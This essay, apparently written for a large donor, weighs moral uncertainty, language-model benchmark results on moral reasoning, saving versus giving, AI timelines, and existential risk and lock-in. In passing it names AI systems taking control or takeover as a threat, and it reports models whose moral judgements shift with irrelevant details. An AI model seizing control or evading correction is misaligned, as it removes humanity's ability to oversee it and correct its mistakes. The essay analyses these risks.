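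A sound finding may also fail to persuade the people who would need to act on it. Williams notes that a large share of the public and of elected legislators reject evolution or human-caused climate change despite near agreement among scientists, and he expects moral findings to fare no better. Concern for digital minds already faces religious opposition. According to *Functional emotions and the Pope’s encyclical on AI* (2026), Pope Leo XIV's encyclical denies that AI systems have experiences, and laboratory evidence may not persuade readers who accept this on his authority. This is a bigger problem for Williams, who needs a whole society to change, than for a donor who needs to convince only her board.

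### How well language models do moral philosophy

AI systems might soon do much of this research, which would affect how much of it is worth paying for now. Cooper and colleagues tested whether language models can recognise a good philosophical argument. They collected 951 critiques of short position texts, rated them by hand, and asked the models to rate them too. They scored each model by how often it ranked two critiques of the same text in the wrong order, with larger penalties where the human ratings were further apart. Random guessing scored 0.173 and the best model, GPT-5, scored 0.080. Letting models reason at length before answering hardly helped, improving Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.090 to 0.086 but worsening Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.098 to 0.112.

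Some mistakes were basic. One position is meant to derive a moral conclusion from the facts that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of her beliefs are true. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, since the premise only reports what she believes. Three human raters gave the critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The results may understate what AI can do now, because all the models date from August 2025 or earlier. They may also overstate how well the models did, because strong and weak critiques in the collection often differ in style.

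In other tests, models analyse moral problems themselves. For *MoReBench* (2025), experts wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 moral scenarios, and leading models met only about 60% to 75% of the criteria. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, attribute the low scores to the test. They had models write criteria too, and on 100 cases the lists from three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the experts' criteria. They also had models rewrite the 44% of the experts' criteria that seemed too specific, which raised the average score across 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

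The second result is not very surprising, because a more general criterion is easier to meet. The first may reflect breadth more than judgement. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model by current standards, covered 81.2% of the experts' points, as scored by an AI judge. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model can do well on this test and still fail in messier situations, where it has to work out for itself what matters.

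For a donor worried about missed concerns, the most useful figures are for points that only the models or only the experts listed. On 100 cases chosen to favour the experts, 11 models listed 5,748 points that the experts had left out, and the experts listed 2,542 that the models had left out. But 2,559 of the models' extra points were about practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. The models also listed dignity, an old value, 50 times when the experts had omitted it, while the reverse happened 4 times. Models seem good at reminding people of considerations they already have words for, which would have greatly helped the merchant of 1700. These tests give no evidence that models can supply a missing concept.

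Noticing what matters in an unfamiliar situation is closer to what the donor needs. *Discerning What Matters* (2025), by Kilov and colleagues, was designed to test this. People compared answers from six models and from non-philosophers on standard dilemmas. Such dilemmas tend to point out the morally relevant features, so the researchers also wrote new scenarios to test moral sensitivity. Zhu and Lazar summarise the models' performance as human level or better under favourable conditions. They also cite work in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

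Training models to argue better may not solve this. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model judged its own moral arguments in a tournament and was rewarded for the arguments that won. According to its subtitle, the training makes models "decisive but pliable", and a donor would not want either quality in a researcher whose verdicts were unsound.

Journals already receive philosophy papers written by AI. One referee, commenting on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), said that such papers often contain an interesting idea, but that about half seem to argue that an AI cannot be a knower. A better test is under way in the *AI Philosophy Competition*, where philosophers including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves will judge essays written mainly by AI. The deadline is 31 October 2026.

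### Research now or later

If AI will make moral research cheaper and better, the donor might do better to wait. Suppose she has to spend her $100 million evenly over ten years, and in five years AI could do the research for $500,000 with a 30% chance of finding the missed concern.

| When she pays for research | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Never | 100 |
| Now only | 112 |
| In five years only | 126 |
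| Both | 134 |

On these numbers, waiting for AI to do the research is better than only researching now, but doing both is best. Early research can improve the first five years of grants, and it might find something the AI would miss. The prospect of AI research lowers the value of early research from 12 units to about 8, or to about 2 if the AI would find everything that human researchers could have found.

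Other considerations favor spending more. The grantmaker who counted a few dozen people working on digital sentience also warned that society may soon make hard-to-reverse decisions about AI systems, and a finding that arrives after those decisions would do less good. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, expects AI systems to face philosophical questions that humans cannot answer for them, so it matters how those systems reason. The table also assumes that the donor can trust what the AI finds. If she can't tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one, later research will produce more false alarms. Human experts can reduce that risk by working out now what a good argument looks like, as Cooper and colleagues did, which took 5 to 15 minutes for each short critique.

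## Saving and building general capacity for unknown problems

A donor can make little use of a moral discovery if she has already spent her money and knows nobody who can act on the discovery. She can save money for problems she cannot yet name. She can also spend some now on things that would help with many problems, such as good forecasting, better institutions and well-trained people.

### The case for waiting

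The economist Philip Trammell argues for patient philanthropy, which means investing money for decades or centuries before giving it away. At 5% a year, $1,000 becomes about $130,000 after a century and $17 million after two. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’…* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), he adds that later donors will know more. A donor two hundred years ago could not have known that bed nets prevent malaria. He also argues that this year is probably not the one in which your money could do the most good, just as a stranger in need whom you pass on the street is probably not the person it could help most.

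Patient investors can earn more partly because most people are impatient. In Trammell's example, a hundred-year lease on a piece of land costs about 90% as much as owning it outright, so someone willing to wait a century can buy ownership that begins when the lease ends for about 10% of the full price.

Even when COVID-19 spread in 2020, Trammell advised patient donors to keep saving. He expected most of the damage to occur within a few years, and governments were already willing to spend on it. He would save the money for crises with unusually long-lasting effects. An overlooked moral wrong could easily be such a crisis. Slavery, for example, lasted for thousands of years.

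Saving also makes sense for a patient donor when other donors are less patient. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) models two funders who support the same cause but discount the future at different rates. In the simplest equilibrium, the impatient funder pays for everything early and the patient one pays for everything later.

Suppose a cause needs money in each of two decades, returns within each decade are logarithmic, and savings earn no interest. A patient funder has $40 million and values both decades equally. An impatient funder has $60 million and values the second decade half as much as the first, so wants $67 million of their combined $100 million spent in the first. If the patient funder waits until the second decade, the impatient one spends all $60 million in the first, and the split is 60/40. If a law makes the patient funder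 spend $20 million in the first decade, the impatient one saves $13 million for the second, and the split becomes the 67/33 that the impatient funder wanted.

In 2021 two American senators proposed a payout requirement for donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money already set aside for charity. Trammell finds that for a very patient funder with a tiny share of a cause's budget, a minimum payout is about as bad as losing the whole fund.

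### What a saved dollar is worth

At 5% a year, $1 grows to $2.65 in 20 years. But a government may seize some of the money, or later trustees may spend it on things the donor would not value. If these losses average 2% a year, she can expect $1.77. Suppose there is also a 3% chance each year that money becomes useless for her purposes, perhaps because of a catastrophe or because nothing worth funding remains. Then:

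expected size after 20 years = (1.05 × 0.98 × 0.97)^20 = 0.96

On these numbers, saving pays only if a dollar will do at least 4% more good in 20 years than it does now. The result is very sensitive to the last input:

| Annual chance that money becomes useless | Expected size after 20 years | Expected size after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.45 | 6.4 |
| 2% | 1.18 | 2.3 |
| 3% | 0.96 | 0.83 |
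| 5% | 0.64 | 0.10 |

The break-even chance is about 2.8%, and nobody can estimate the actual chance to within a percentage point. This uncertainty favours waiting. If 1% and 5% are equally likely, the expected size after a century is 3.2, compared with 0.83 if the chance is known to be 3%, their average.

People also disagree about how long endowments last. Many Islamic charitable endowments that were meant to be permanent have closed. In an exchange quoted in *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?*, Trammell points out that these failures were not independent. If there is a 0.5% chance each year that conquerors seize everything, an endowment has a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. If its founders had split it into a billion tiny endowments, one conquest would have destroyed them all, and a historian counting the failures might put the odds of survival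 below one in a billion. His critic doubts that any legal structure can keep a charity going for centuries.

The 2% loss includes every change in the trustees' values, but a donor who thinks she has missed something should welcome some changes. If the merchant of 1700 had left his money in trust for a hospital and a school, trustees bound by his instructions could never have spent it on animals, but trustees free to do so could also have spent it on themselves. If the donor would, on reflection, approve of the changes behind half of that 2%, the loss falls to 1% a year and the 20-year figure rises from 0.96 to 1.18.

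Later opportunities may well be worse for a donor who helps poor people. If the recipients' incomes grow by 2% a year, and the good a dollar does is inversely proportional to income, the 0.96 falls to 0.65. A commenter on *A simple case for patient philanthropy* adds that other donors may soon fill the budgets of the best health charities, so someone who waits would miss the chance to fund them.

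In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) imagines giving $10 billion to poor people who then invest it themselves at 7% a year. Since recipients can do this, a donor who thinks waiting would benefit them could give now and let them decide. This argument is persuasive if the aim is to help those recipients, but less so if it is to help people a century from now, whose interests today's recipients have no particular reason to protect.

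Even a patient fund should eventually spend, because each extra dollar does less good as the fund grows. According to a comment on the forum post *Phil Trammell: The case for ignoring the world's current problems*, it should start spending when the gains from further investment only just balance risks such as extinction and seizure.

### Whether the present is unusually influential

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history" and that the next few centuries would be humanity's most dangerous and decisive. If he was right, a donor who wants to influence the long-term future has a strong reason not to wait.

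In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) argues that we probably don't live at the most influential time in history. His first argument is from base rates. If humanity will last a million centuries and each is equally likely to be the most influential, ours starts with a one-in-a-million chance, and it would take extraordinary evidence to bring that close to even. His second argument is inductive. People have become better at understanding and shaping the future, so we should expect later generations to do more with the same resources than we can.

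The base rate depends on treating all centuries alike. Suppose instead that each century has a 10% chance of settling humanity's future, provided no earlier one has done so. The chance that ours is decisive is then 10%, however many centuries follow, because the future would probably be settled before most of them arrived. In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) criticises both of MacAskill's arguments and finds ambiguities in his definition of an influential time. The definition matters to donors because an extra dollar may change little even in a century when humanity decides a great deal.

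A donor can also believe that a more influential century is coming and still spend now, because her money might not last until then. On the original numbers, each dollar she saves for a century has an expected size of $0.83. *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* leans towards spending now, whether or not a donor thinks this is a special time. It is slightly more favourable to saving for donors who do think so. This makes sense if they expect the decisive moment in ten years, because their money has to last only that long.

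### How forecasts of advanced AI change the sum

Advanced AI could make saved money useless, or far more useful, and forecasts of when it will arrive differ by decades. Forecasts from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, are among the earliest. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimate that the length of the tasks leading AI systems can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If that continued, systems that can do 16-hour tasks would be able to do 2,000-hour tasks, about a working year, about two and a half years later. This extrapolates well beyond what current tests can measure reliably.

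The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a more demanding definition, counting AI as generally intelligent only when it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such AI exists before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Part of the gap between the two groups' outlooks comes from the definitions, since a system could complete a year of programming and still fall short in some other profession. The institute thinks recent test results show that the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

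An 80% chance that advanced AI arrives, with a median date of 2050 if it does, implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050, or about 2% a year. Someone who takes the faster trend seriously might instead put the chance at 50% by 2032, or about 11% a year. The next table replaces the flat 3% with these two forecasts and shows what $1 saved for 20 years is worth, depending on how useful a dollar is once advanced AI exists.

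| Usefulness of a dollar after advanced AI arrives | 40% chance by 2050 | 50% chance by 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Useless | 1.16 | 0.18 |
| Half as useful | 1.46 | 0.97 |
| Just as useful | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Twice as useful | 2.39 | 3.37 |

On the slower forecast, saving beats spending even if advanced AI makes money worthless, as long as today's opportunities are no better than later ones. On the faster forecast, the decision depends almost entirely on how useful money will be after advanced AI arrives. Money could be useless if AI has taken control, if everyone is rich, or if people have already made the important decisions. But *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025) suggests that shares in companies exposed to AI could rise tenfold or more in value. MacAskill also expects organisations to be able to buy as much AI labour as they can afford, without recruiting anyone.

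A donor who leans towards the faster forecast could save for a few years and spend when advanced AI looks close. That requires a clear signal and people who can use the money at short notice.

### Broad and targeted work

Beckstead distinguished broad from targeted attempts to influence the distant future in his thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). Targeted work aims at a specific effect, such as preventing a particular kind of pandemic, while broad work aims at benefits that nobody can foresee in detail. In a talk that year, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, he described broad work as improving humanity's capacity to deal with many possible challenges. Uncommitted money and better institutions, forecasting and education all fit that description.

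The EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* distinguishes the number of steps between an action and its effect from the number of paths connecting them. Suppose a scholarship programme could prove useful in ten independent ways, each needing five steps with an 80% chance of success. Each path has a 33% chance of working, but the chance that at least one works is 98%. A campaign for a single treaty that needs five such steps has a 33% chance of success. The programme's advantage shrinks if its paths share a weak point. If all ten also depend on advanced AI turning out well, and the chance of that is 50%, the programme's chance falls to 49%, and working on AI directly may be better.

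The best argument for broad work here is that a donor does not have to identify the problem in advance. Suppose a targeted grant does 10 units of good if its problem is the one that matters, and nothing otherwise, while a broad grant does 1 unit whichever problem it is. The targeted grant is better if its problem has more than a 10% chance of being the one that matters. If nobody has thought of the problem yet, only the broad grant is possible. *Broad vs. narrow interventions* adds that broad work is commonly thought to have the better historical record, though people in the past had fewer specific long-term dangers to target.

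However, general capacity also helps people who use it badly. In 1700, better ships and insurance helped slave traders as well as other merchants. If 70% of the extra capacity goes to people who do good with it and 30% to people who do equal harm, the net benefit is only 40% of what it would be if everyone used it well. In the compass model, such work makes society travel faster without correcting its direction. Work that helps people notice mistakes is safer than work that only makes them more effective, but the two are hard to separate, because a good forecaster can warn a government about a disaster or help it win an unjust war.

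Broad work is also hard to measure. MacAskill wants effective altruists to put more effort into their culture, by which he means things like changing their minds quickly when the evidence changes. He thinks this is neglected partly because it is easier to count money and recruits. He sketches how the inputs combine:

good done = A × money^α × labour^(1 − α)

In the formula, A stands for culture, institutions and knowledge, and MacAskill thinks α, the exponent on money, is below 0.5 for work on the long-term future. If α is 0.4 and the whole movement saves until it has 2.65 times as much money, but no more people and no better ideas, it does only 48% more good. If money and labour both double, a 10% improvement in A does twice as much good. This supports spending on people and knowledge as well as saving. However, MacAskill presents the formula as a rough guide, and AI labour could make money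 a much better substitute for people.

Training takes time, so the forecasts also matter here. MacAskill estimates that students typically need about three years before they contribute much to AI safety. If the odds of advanced AI arriving are the same each year, a student who then has a 40-year career could expect to work for about 25 years before it arrives on the slower forecast, but only about 6 on the faster one.

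### Preparing for problems besides alignment

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. Human decisions would not speed up to match. If the past century had happened ten times faster, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the view that alignment is the only problem that matters in such a period. Some people hold this view because they expect AI to take over if we fail to align it, and to be able to solve everything else if we succeed. Besides AI takeover, MacAskill and Moorhouse list new weapons, seizures of power by people using AI, values that become permanent, the treatment of digital minds, claims to resources in space, reckless competition, and damage to public reasoning. They also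 include "unknown unknowns", and doubt that even someone trying hard in 1925 could have foreseen many of the century's major challenges and ideas.

They accept that some work can wait. They see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that changes people's preferences, because both will probably arrive late, when AI can help. Other preparations cannot wait:

- **Preventing AI-assisted coups.** Someone could seize power with AI of intermediate ability. More capable AI would then come too late to help, because the people who had seized power would control it.
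- **Agreeing to share power.** The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resources to a 20% chance of everything. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to make that deal.
- **Setting early rules.** MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last important one stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.
- **Getting help sooner.** Governments can let officials use advanced AI and train them before a crisis. Developers can decide how AI systems should behave when, say, a president's order may conflict with the constitution.

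For problems nobody has foreseen, MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly recommend improving decision-making in general, including by using AI tools that check arguments and make forecasts. They also suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that the intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. A patient donor could use the same sign to decide when to start spending.

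In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill applies this to the effective altruism movement. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any mental task as well as an expert.) He would keep the classic causes and add, among others, AI welfare and rights, the character of AI systems, protecting democracy, and space governance. He suggests about 15% of people in the movement should work mainly outside the classic causes for now, rising to 30% or more. Few organisations in the new areas can employ anyone yet, so he expects most people to take other jobs and be ready to switch.

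One commenter replied that good work depends on years of practice, and that moving people to the next cause too quickly would waste that practice. MacAskill answered that he expects more change in the next two decades than in the past two centuries, so he would be surprised if the old priorities stayed right throughout.

Wei Dai, another commenter, doubts that people can solve some of these problems without pausing AI development for decades. Protecting people from manipulation by AI, for instance, may require a much better understanding of how philosophy makes progress. He fears that a movement built around these problems would become attached to its own solutions and make a pause harder to achieve. MacAskill, who favours slowing down, replied that short delays are the most valuable. If value rises with the logarithm of the time available, extending that time from six months to a year adds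 as much value as extending it from ten years to twenty, and is far easier.

Dai answered that the value of a pause may rise differently if several problems all need solving. In his example, the chance of solving one problem is 50% with no pause, 75% after ten years and 87.5% after twenty, so the first decade adds twice as much as the second. If four such independent problems must all be solved, the chances of success are 6%, 32% and 59%, and the second decade adds slightly more than the first. If so, short delays and early preparation may leave most of the danger in place.

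A commenter who studies how people might gradually lose influence to AI had a different worry, that effective altruists tend to think in terms of consequences and individuals and may miss problems that concern cultures or institutions. This commenter would not press a button that doubled the number of people working on these topics if the newcomers all thought this way. The same worry applies to a donor who pays to train people for unknown problems, since people who share her assumptions are likely to overlook what she overlooks.

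## Keeping the ability to correct moral mistakes

A donor may overlook a moral concern and never discover it, and so may the people she trains. Later generations could still correct the mistake if they exist, are free to reconsider it, and can change what they inherit. Some philosophers conclude that the best response to moral ignorance is to protect humanity's chance of correcting its mistakes, above all by preventing extinction.

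### Bostrom's argument and Ord's plan

Nick Bostrom made this case in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013). An existential risk, as he defines it, threatens either extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. A world dictatorship that never fell could count even if it killed nobody. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Our present ideas about what is valuable may be confused, and we may be unable even to imagine the best outcomes.
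2. Later people may understand these things better.
3. Extinction, or a permanently bad society, would take away their chance to use that understanding.
4. So preventing such catastrophes is worth a great deal on many moral views, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

This gives the donor some guidance even about moral theories she cannot describe, since under most of them it should help if somebody is around to discover them.

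Toby Ord turned the idea into a plan in *The Precipice* (2020). *What is existential security* quotes its three phases: humanity first reaches existential security, where the risk of catastrophe is low and stays low, then goes through a "Long Reflection", and only then works to achieve its potential. Security comes first because small risks add up. If the risk is 0.1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand. In the passage that opens *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord describes the second phase as a time to consider, without hurry, which possible future would be best.

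### What the option is worth

Option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open because better information may arrive. Here the choice is whether to correct a moral mistake, and its value has three factors:

option value of survival = chance that successors find the better view × chance that they act on it once found × value at stake

Suppose the chances are 50% and 30%, and correcting the mistake would add 100 units of good to the future. Keeping humanity alive then adds only 15 of those units in expectation, on top of whatever the uncorrected future is worth.

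Even this may be too optimistic. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider the option of not settling space if settlement would do more harm than good. To use this option well, our successors would need better values than ours or a better grasp of the facts. They would also need to act on moral reasons against strong economic incentives, and to coordinate well enough that no group settled space on its own. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think each of these requirements may have a high threshold, so that modest progress creates no option value. If successors had an independent 60% chance of passing each of the three thresholds, they would have about a 22% chance of passing all three.

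The chance that successors would be able and willing to stop also differs between good and bad futures. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* argues that a society able to reflect, agree and stop would be unlikely to have become a dystopia in the first place. Suppose a large future has a 60% chance of being worth 100 and a 40% chance of being worth −100, and successors could halt a bad one at 0. If they were always able and willing to do so, the option would be worth 40. If the chance were 15%, it would be worth 6. But that 15% might be an average of 23% in good futures and 3% in bad ones. There is nothing to halt in a good future, so only the 3% counts, and the option is worth 1.2.

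This is a strong objection to counting on successors to shut down a terrible future, but it is weaker against the donor's version of the argument. She hopes that a fairly decent society will notice something it has missed, as Britain did when it abolished a slave trade that had made many of its citizens rich. Such a society has something serious to correct and enough freedom to correct it. A commenter on the same essay complained that its title could lead readers to think that keeping options open never works, when the essay is about extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz likewise say that their low estimate covers only the decision not to settle space.

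### Whether successors would want to correct anything

Brauner and Grosse-Holz are fairly hopeful about our descendants' values. If our descendants care about moral reflection, they will probably have more time for it than we do, better philosophy and more knowledge of what other beings experience. If they don't care about it, their aims are much more likely to be unrelated to ours than exactly opposed, because vastly more possible aims are unrelated to ours.

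*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives reasons to doubt that people will be motivated to correct their moral mistakes. People rarely act as though they were deeply ignorant about morality and eager to learn more. Politicians pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is wrong. Someone might suspect that years of ethical reflection would lead them to spend their money on strangers rather than on a birthday present for their partner, but still buy the present.

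Greater wealth might help, since people who already have all they want for themselves can afford to be generous. But Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires, who have about $16 trillion between them, could earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, yet they give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that. A rich person can also keep wanting more as they get richer, for example if they want more monuments than their rival.

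Past moral progress gives limited reassurance, because oppressed groups won much of it by campaigning for themselves, which animals and future people cannot do. If future engineers can make digital minds that have experiences, they could also design them never to complain. A moral concern that people still overlook after centuries of such campaigns is fairly likely to involve victims who cannot speak up, or no victims at all, so campaigning by victims may not correct the mistake.

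### Views that put suffering first

Step 4 of Bostrom's argument is plausible on many moral views, but some give little reason to want a larger future. Suppose a future would contain 5 units of suffering for every 100 of happiness. Someone who weighs the two equally would value it at +95. Someone who gives suffering 30 times as much weight would value it at −50, and would consider a future a million times bigger to be a million times worse. Tomasik (2013), in *Values spreading is often more important than extinction risk*, has mixed feelings about efforts to prevent extinction because of what settling space might lead to.

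Averaging over the two views doesn't give a stable answer. At 80% credence in the first view and 20% in the second, the future is worth 0.8 × 95 − 0.2 × 50 = 66. If the second view counts suffering 100 times as much, its score falls to −400 and the average becomes −4.

The option-value reply is that survival should appeal to both sides, because successors who come to agree with the suffering-focused view can decide not to expand. Lukas Gloor, quoted at length in *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, answers that this gives the view influence only where it is least needed, because careful and compassionate successors would avoid most of the terrible futures anyway. He expects most future suffering to come from events that become irreversible before anyone compassionate is in control.

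Gloor still accepts that option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, especially for someone with substantial credence in views that value a large future. After a long reflection, successors might still have some suffering to prevent, and they might learn something that changes their assessment of the risks. If many of them came to favour a large future, that would also be some evidence that it held more of what they valued.

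Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply more directly that they expect many more people to want to create happy minds than miserable ones. They conclude that settling space looks bad only on views that put relatively strong weight on suffering. However, people can cause enormous suffering without wanting to. Farmers built factory farms to sell cheap meat, and the harm to animals was a side effect. A commenter on the essay that quotes Gloor adds that humans in full control might accept vast suffering in exchange for other things they value, or inflict it on outsiders as punishment.

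Extinction is still not a sensible goal, even for someone with a suffering-focused view, because other civilisations might settle the same space and anyone who tried to cause it would make enemies of nearly everyone. The essay quoting Gloor recommends instead that some resources go to making the future better if humanity survives. Preventing the worst outcomes is good on every view discussed here, so a donor who is unsure which view is right has less reason to hesitate over funding that work.

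### How mistakes could become permanent

Lock-in is a state in which values or institutions become so persistent that later correction is very hard. Past societies escaped many of their errors because rulers died, empires fell, and children grew up with different ideas from their parents. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists developments, fairly likely within the lifetimes of people alive today, that could weaken these escapes:

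- **Institutions enforced by AI.** Laws now depend on officials who retire, take bribes or change their minds. AI systems that could keep exact copies of their instructions might enforce the same rules indefinitely.
- **Worldwide concentration of power.** A regime with no rivals has nobody to lose to, and its subjects have no foreign example to copy.
- **Settlement of space.** The first settlers could claim nearly all the resources that people will ever be able to reach. Later agreement between distant settlements would be difficult.
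- **Beings that do not age.** A ruler or voter who never dies need never make way for someone with other views.
- **The design of new minds and the editing of existing ones.** People could give their successors fixed values, or remove their own capacity for doubt.

The essay estimates that events this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured as expected variance. It attributes most of that third to things other than extinction or AI taking control, so a donor who focuses only on those two threats would address less than half of it. The essay expresses little confidence that the listed events will happen, so the fraction is best read as a rough judgement.

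Lock-in is not always bad. One commenter on the option-value essay noted that an undesirable lock-in might prevent something worse, and another noted that keeping options open includes keeping the option to lose control. Few people would want the ban on slavery to expire every twenty years unless voters renewed it. A society could make particular policies easy to change while firmly protecting the means of changing them, such as elections and free speech. But that would lock in those procedures, and a future moral discovery might concern them.

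Ord's long reflection runs into the same difficulty. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* points out that a country or company that exploited resources beyond Earth could outgrow all the others without fighting a war. It suggests delaying space settlement and restricting such resource grabs to keep options open. But a delay lasting centuries would require someone powerful enough to stop everyone who would rather not wait, and they could also end the reflection on their own terms.

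### Why surviving may not be enough

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that humanity could avoid both extinction and tyranny and still miss most of what it might have achieved. The essay is part of *Better Futures*, the Forethought series that also includes the work on convergence and lock-in. They call a future near-best if it has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future, and mostly-great if it has at least 50%. Extinction has zero value. They define these percentages by comparing futures with gambles, so a future has less than half the value of the best one if a 50% chance of the best future and a 50% chance of extinction would be preferable to it.

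They test the claim on a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live in freedom, peace and plenty, nature recovers, and animals hardly suffer. On some views, a single flaw would still lose most of the possible value, and the inhabitants might not notice it because they could all be content. They might own digital minds that deserve freedom. They might pursue happiness when friendship and knowledge matter more, or the reverse. They might stay in one solar system when, on a view that adds up welfare, a galaxy of flourishing lives could be worth billions of times as much.

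Moorhouse and MacAskill model the value of a future as the product of several factors, to show how one flaw can do so much damage. If four factors score 0.95 and the fifth scores 0.1, their average is 0.78 but their product is 0.08. In one version of the model, each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The published results match a model with five independent factors, in which the future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48 and the average future about 0.03.

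The result depends heavily on an assumption about how the factors combine. The table keeps the same five factors and counts a future as mostly-great if its score is at least half the 99.9th-percentile score.

| How the five factors combine | Share of futures that are mostly-great |
|---|---|
| Multiplied, independent of one another | Under 2% |
| Multiplied, all rising and falling together | 13% |
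| Added, independent of one another | 69% |

A society wise enough to treat digital minds well may also be wise about welfare and population, so treating the factors as fully independent is probably too pessimistic. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* raises two other objections. First, the factors never fall below zero, so the model leaves out futures worse than extinction. Second, if there were hundreds of factors rather than five, the average future would be so far below the best that work on improving it would matter far more than work on survival, a more extreme conclusion than MacAskill draws.

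Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that the target stays narrow on most ways of measuring value. If value grows in proportion to resources, even an ideal society throughout the Milky Way achieves only one part in 20 billion of the best possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. A ceiling on value widens the target only if the ceiling is fairly low, applies to what humanity adds rather than to the whole universe, and lets goods make up for bads. They find such views implausible. Many people will find it at least as implausible that a peaceful galaxy is nearly worthless by comparison. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a world with a tiny fraction of the best possible value can still be wonderful, since its joy and freedom would be real.

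### Convergence and trade

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it, but Forethought thinks they are unlikely to agree broadly on where to aim. People today agree on health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, someone who values bliss and someone who values satisfied preferences would want quite different lives. People may also agree now because they have done so little reflection. Their views could diverge as they reflect more, just as two people who walk in different directions from the same spot are still close after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

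The argument is meant to work whether or not there is a moral truth. If there is one, it may be so strange that people who learn it don't want to act on it. If there isn't, people who start from different intuitions have little reason to settle on identical values. The second claim is more persuasive, because nobody knows how strange the moral truth would be, and abolition and religious toleration once seemed strange too.

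Forethought places more hope in moral trade between people with different values, which also inspired the bargaining approach. If most people wanted a common-sense utopia and a few wanted as much welfare as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have every other reachable galaxy. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Trade might therefore work even if people who care about the correct moral view had only a small share of power.

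Trade works less well when two people each want every galaxy for different purposes. Trade also gives people a reason to make threats. Someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to torture them unless an animal advocate gave up resources, and on views that weigh suffering heavily, carrying out a few such threats could cancel most of the good in the future. If only a handful of people hold power, there may be nobody among them who would trade to promote the correct moral view.

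MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at under 1% of its maximum. He raised this to nearly 10% because of the hope of trade and convergence, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after further study. If 7.5% is right and humanity has a 90% chance of survival, removing all risk of extinction would raise the expected value of the future from 6.75% to 7.5% of the maximum. Doubling the value of surviving futures instead would raise it to 13.5%. This doesn't show that a dollar spent on improving surviving futures does more good than one spent on preventing extinction, because nobody has a tested way to double the value of the future.

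### Three things to pay for

Bostrom's 2013 paper proposed "maxipok", a rule of thumb that says to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule makes most sense if surviving futures are all about equally good. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects a version of this assumption, on which almost every future is either near-best or nearly worthless, because groups with different values may divide the future's resources. Many futures would then fall between these extremes in value.

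Donors therefore need to consider separately the chance that people survive, the chance that they find the better view, and the chance that they act on it. The second depends on freedom to reflect, and the third on institutions that people can change. The table uses the earlier figures of 50% and 30%, a stake of 100, and a 90% chance of survival. It shows what adding ten percentage points to each chance would achieve, depending on how good the future would be without the correction.

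| Improvement | Uncorrected future worth 40 | Uncorrected future worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 13.5 |
| Survival, from 90% to 100% | 55.0 | 15.0 |
| Finding the better view, from 50% to 60% | 52.2 | 16.2 |
| Acting on it, from 30% to 40% | 54.0 | 18.0 |

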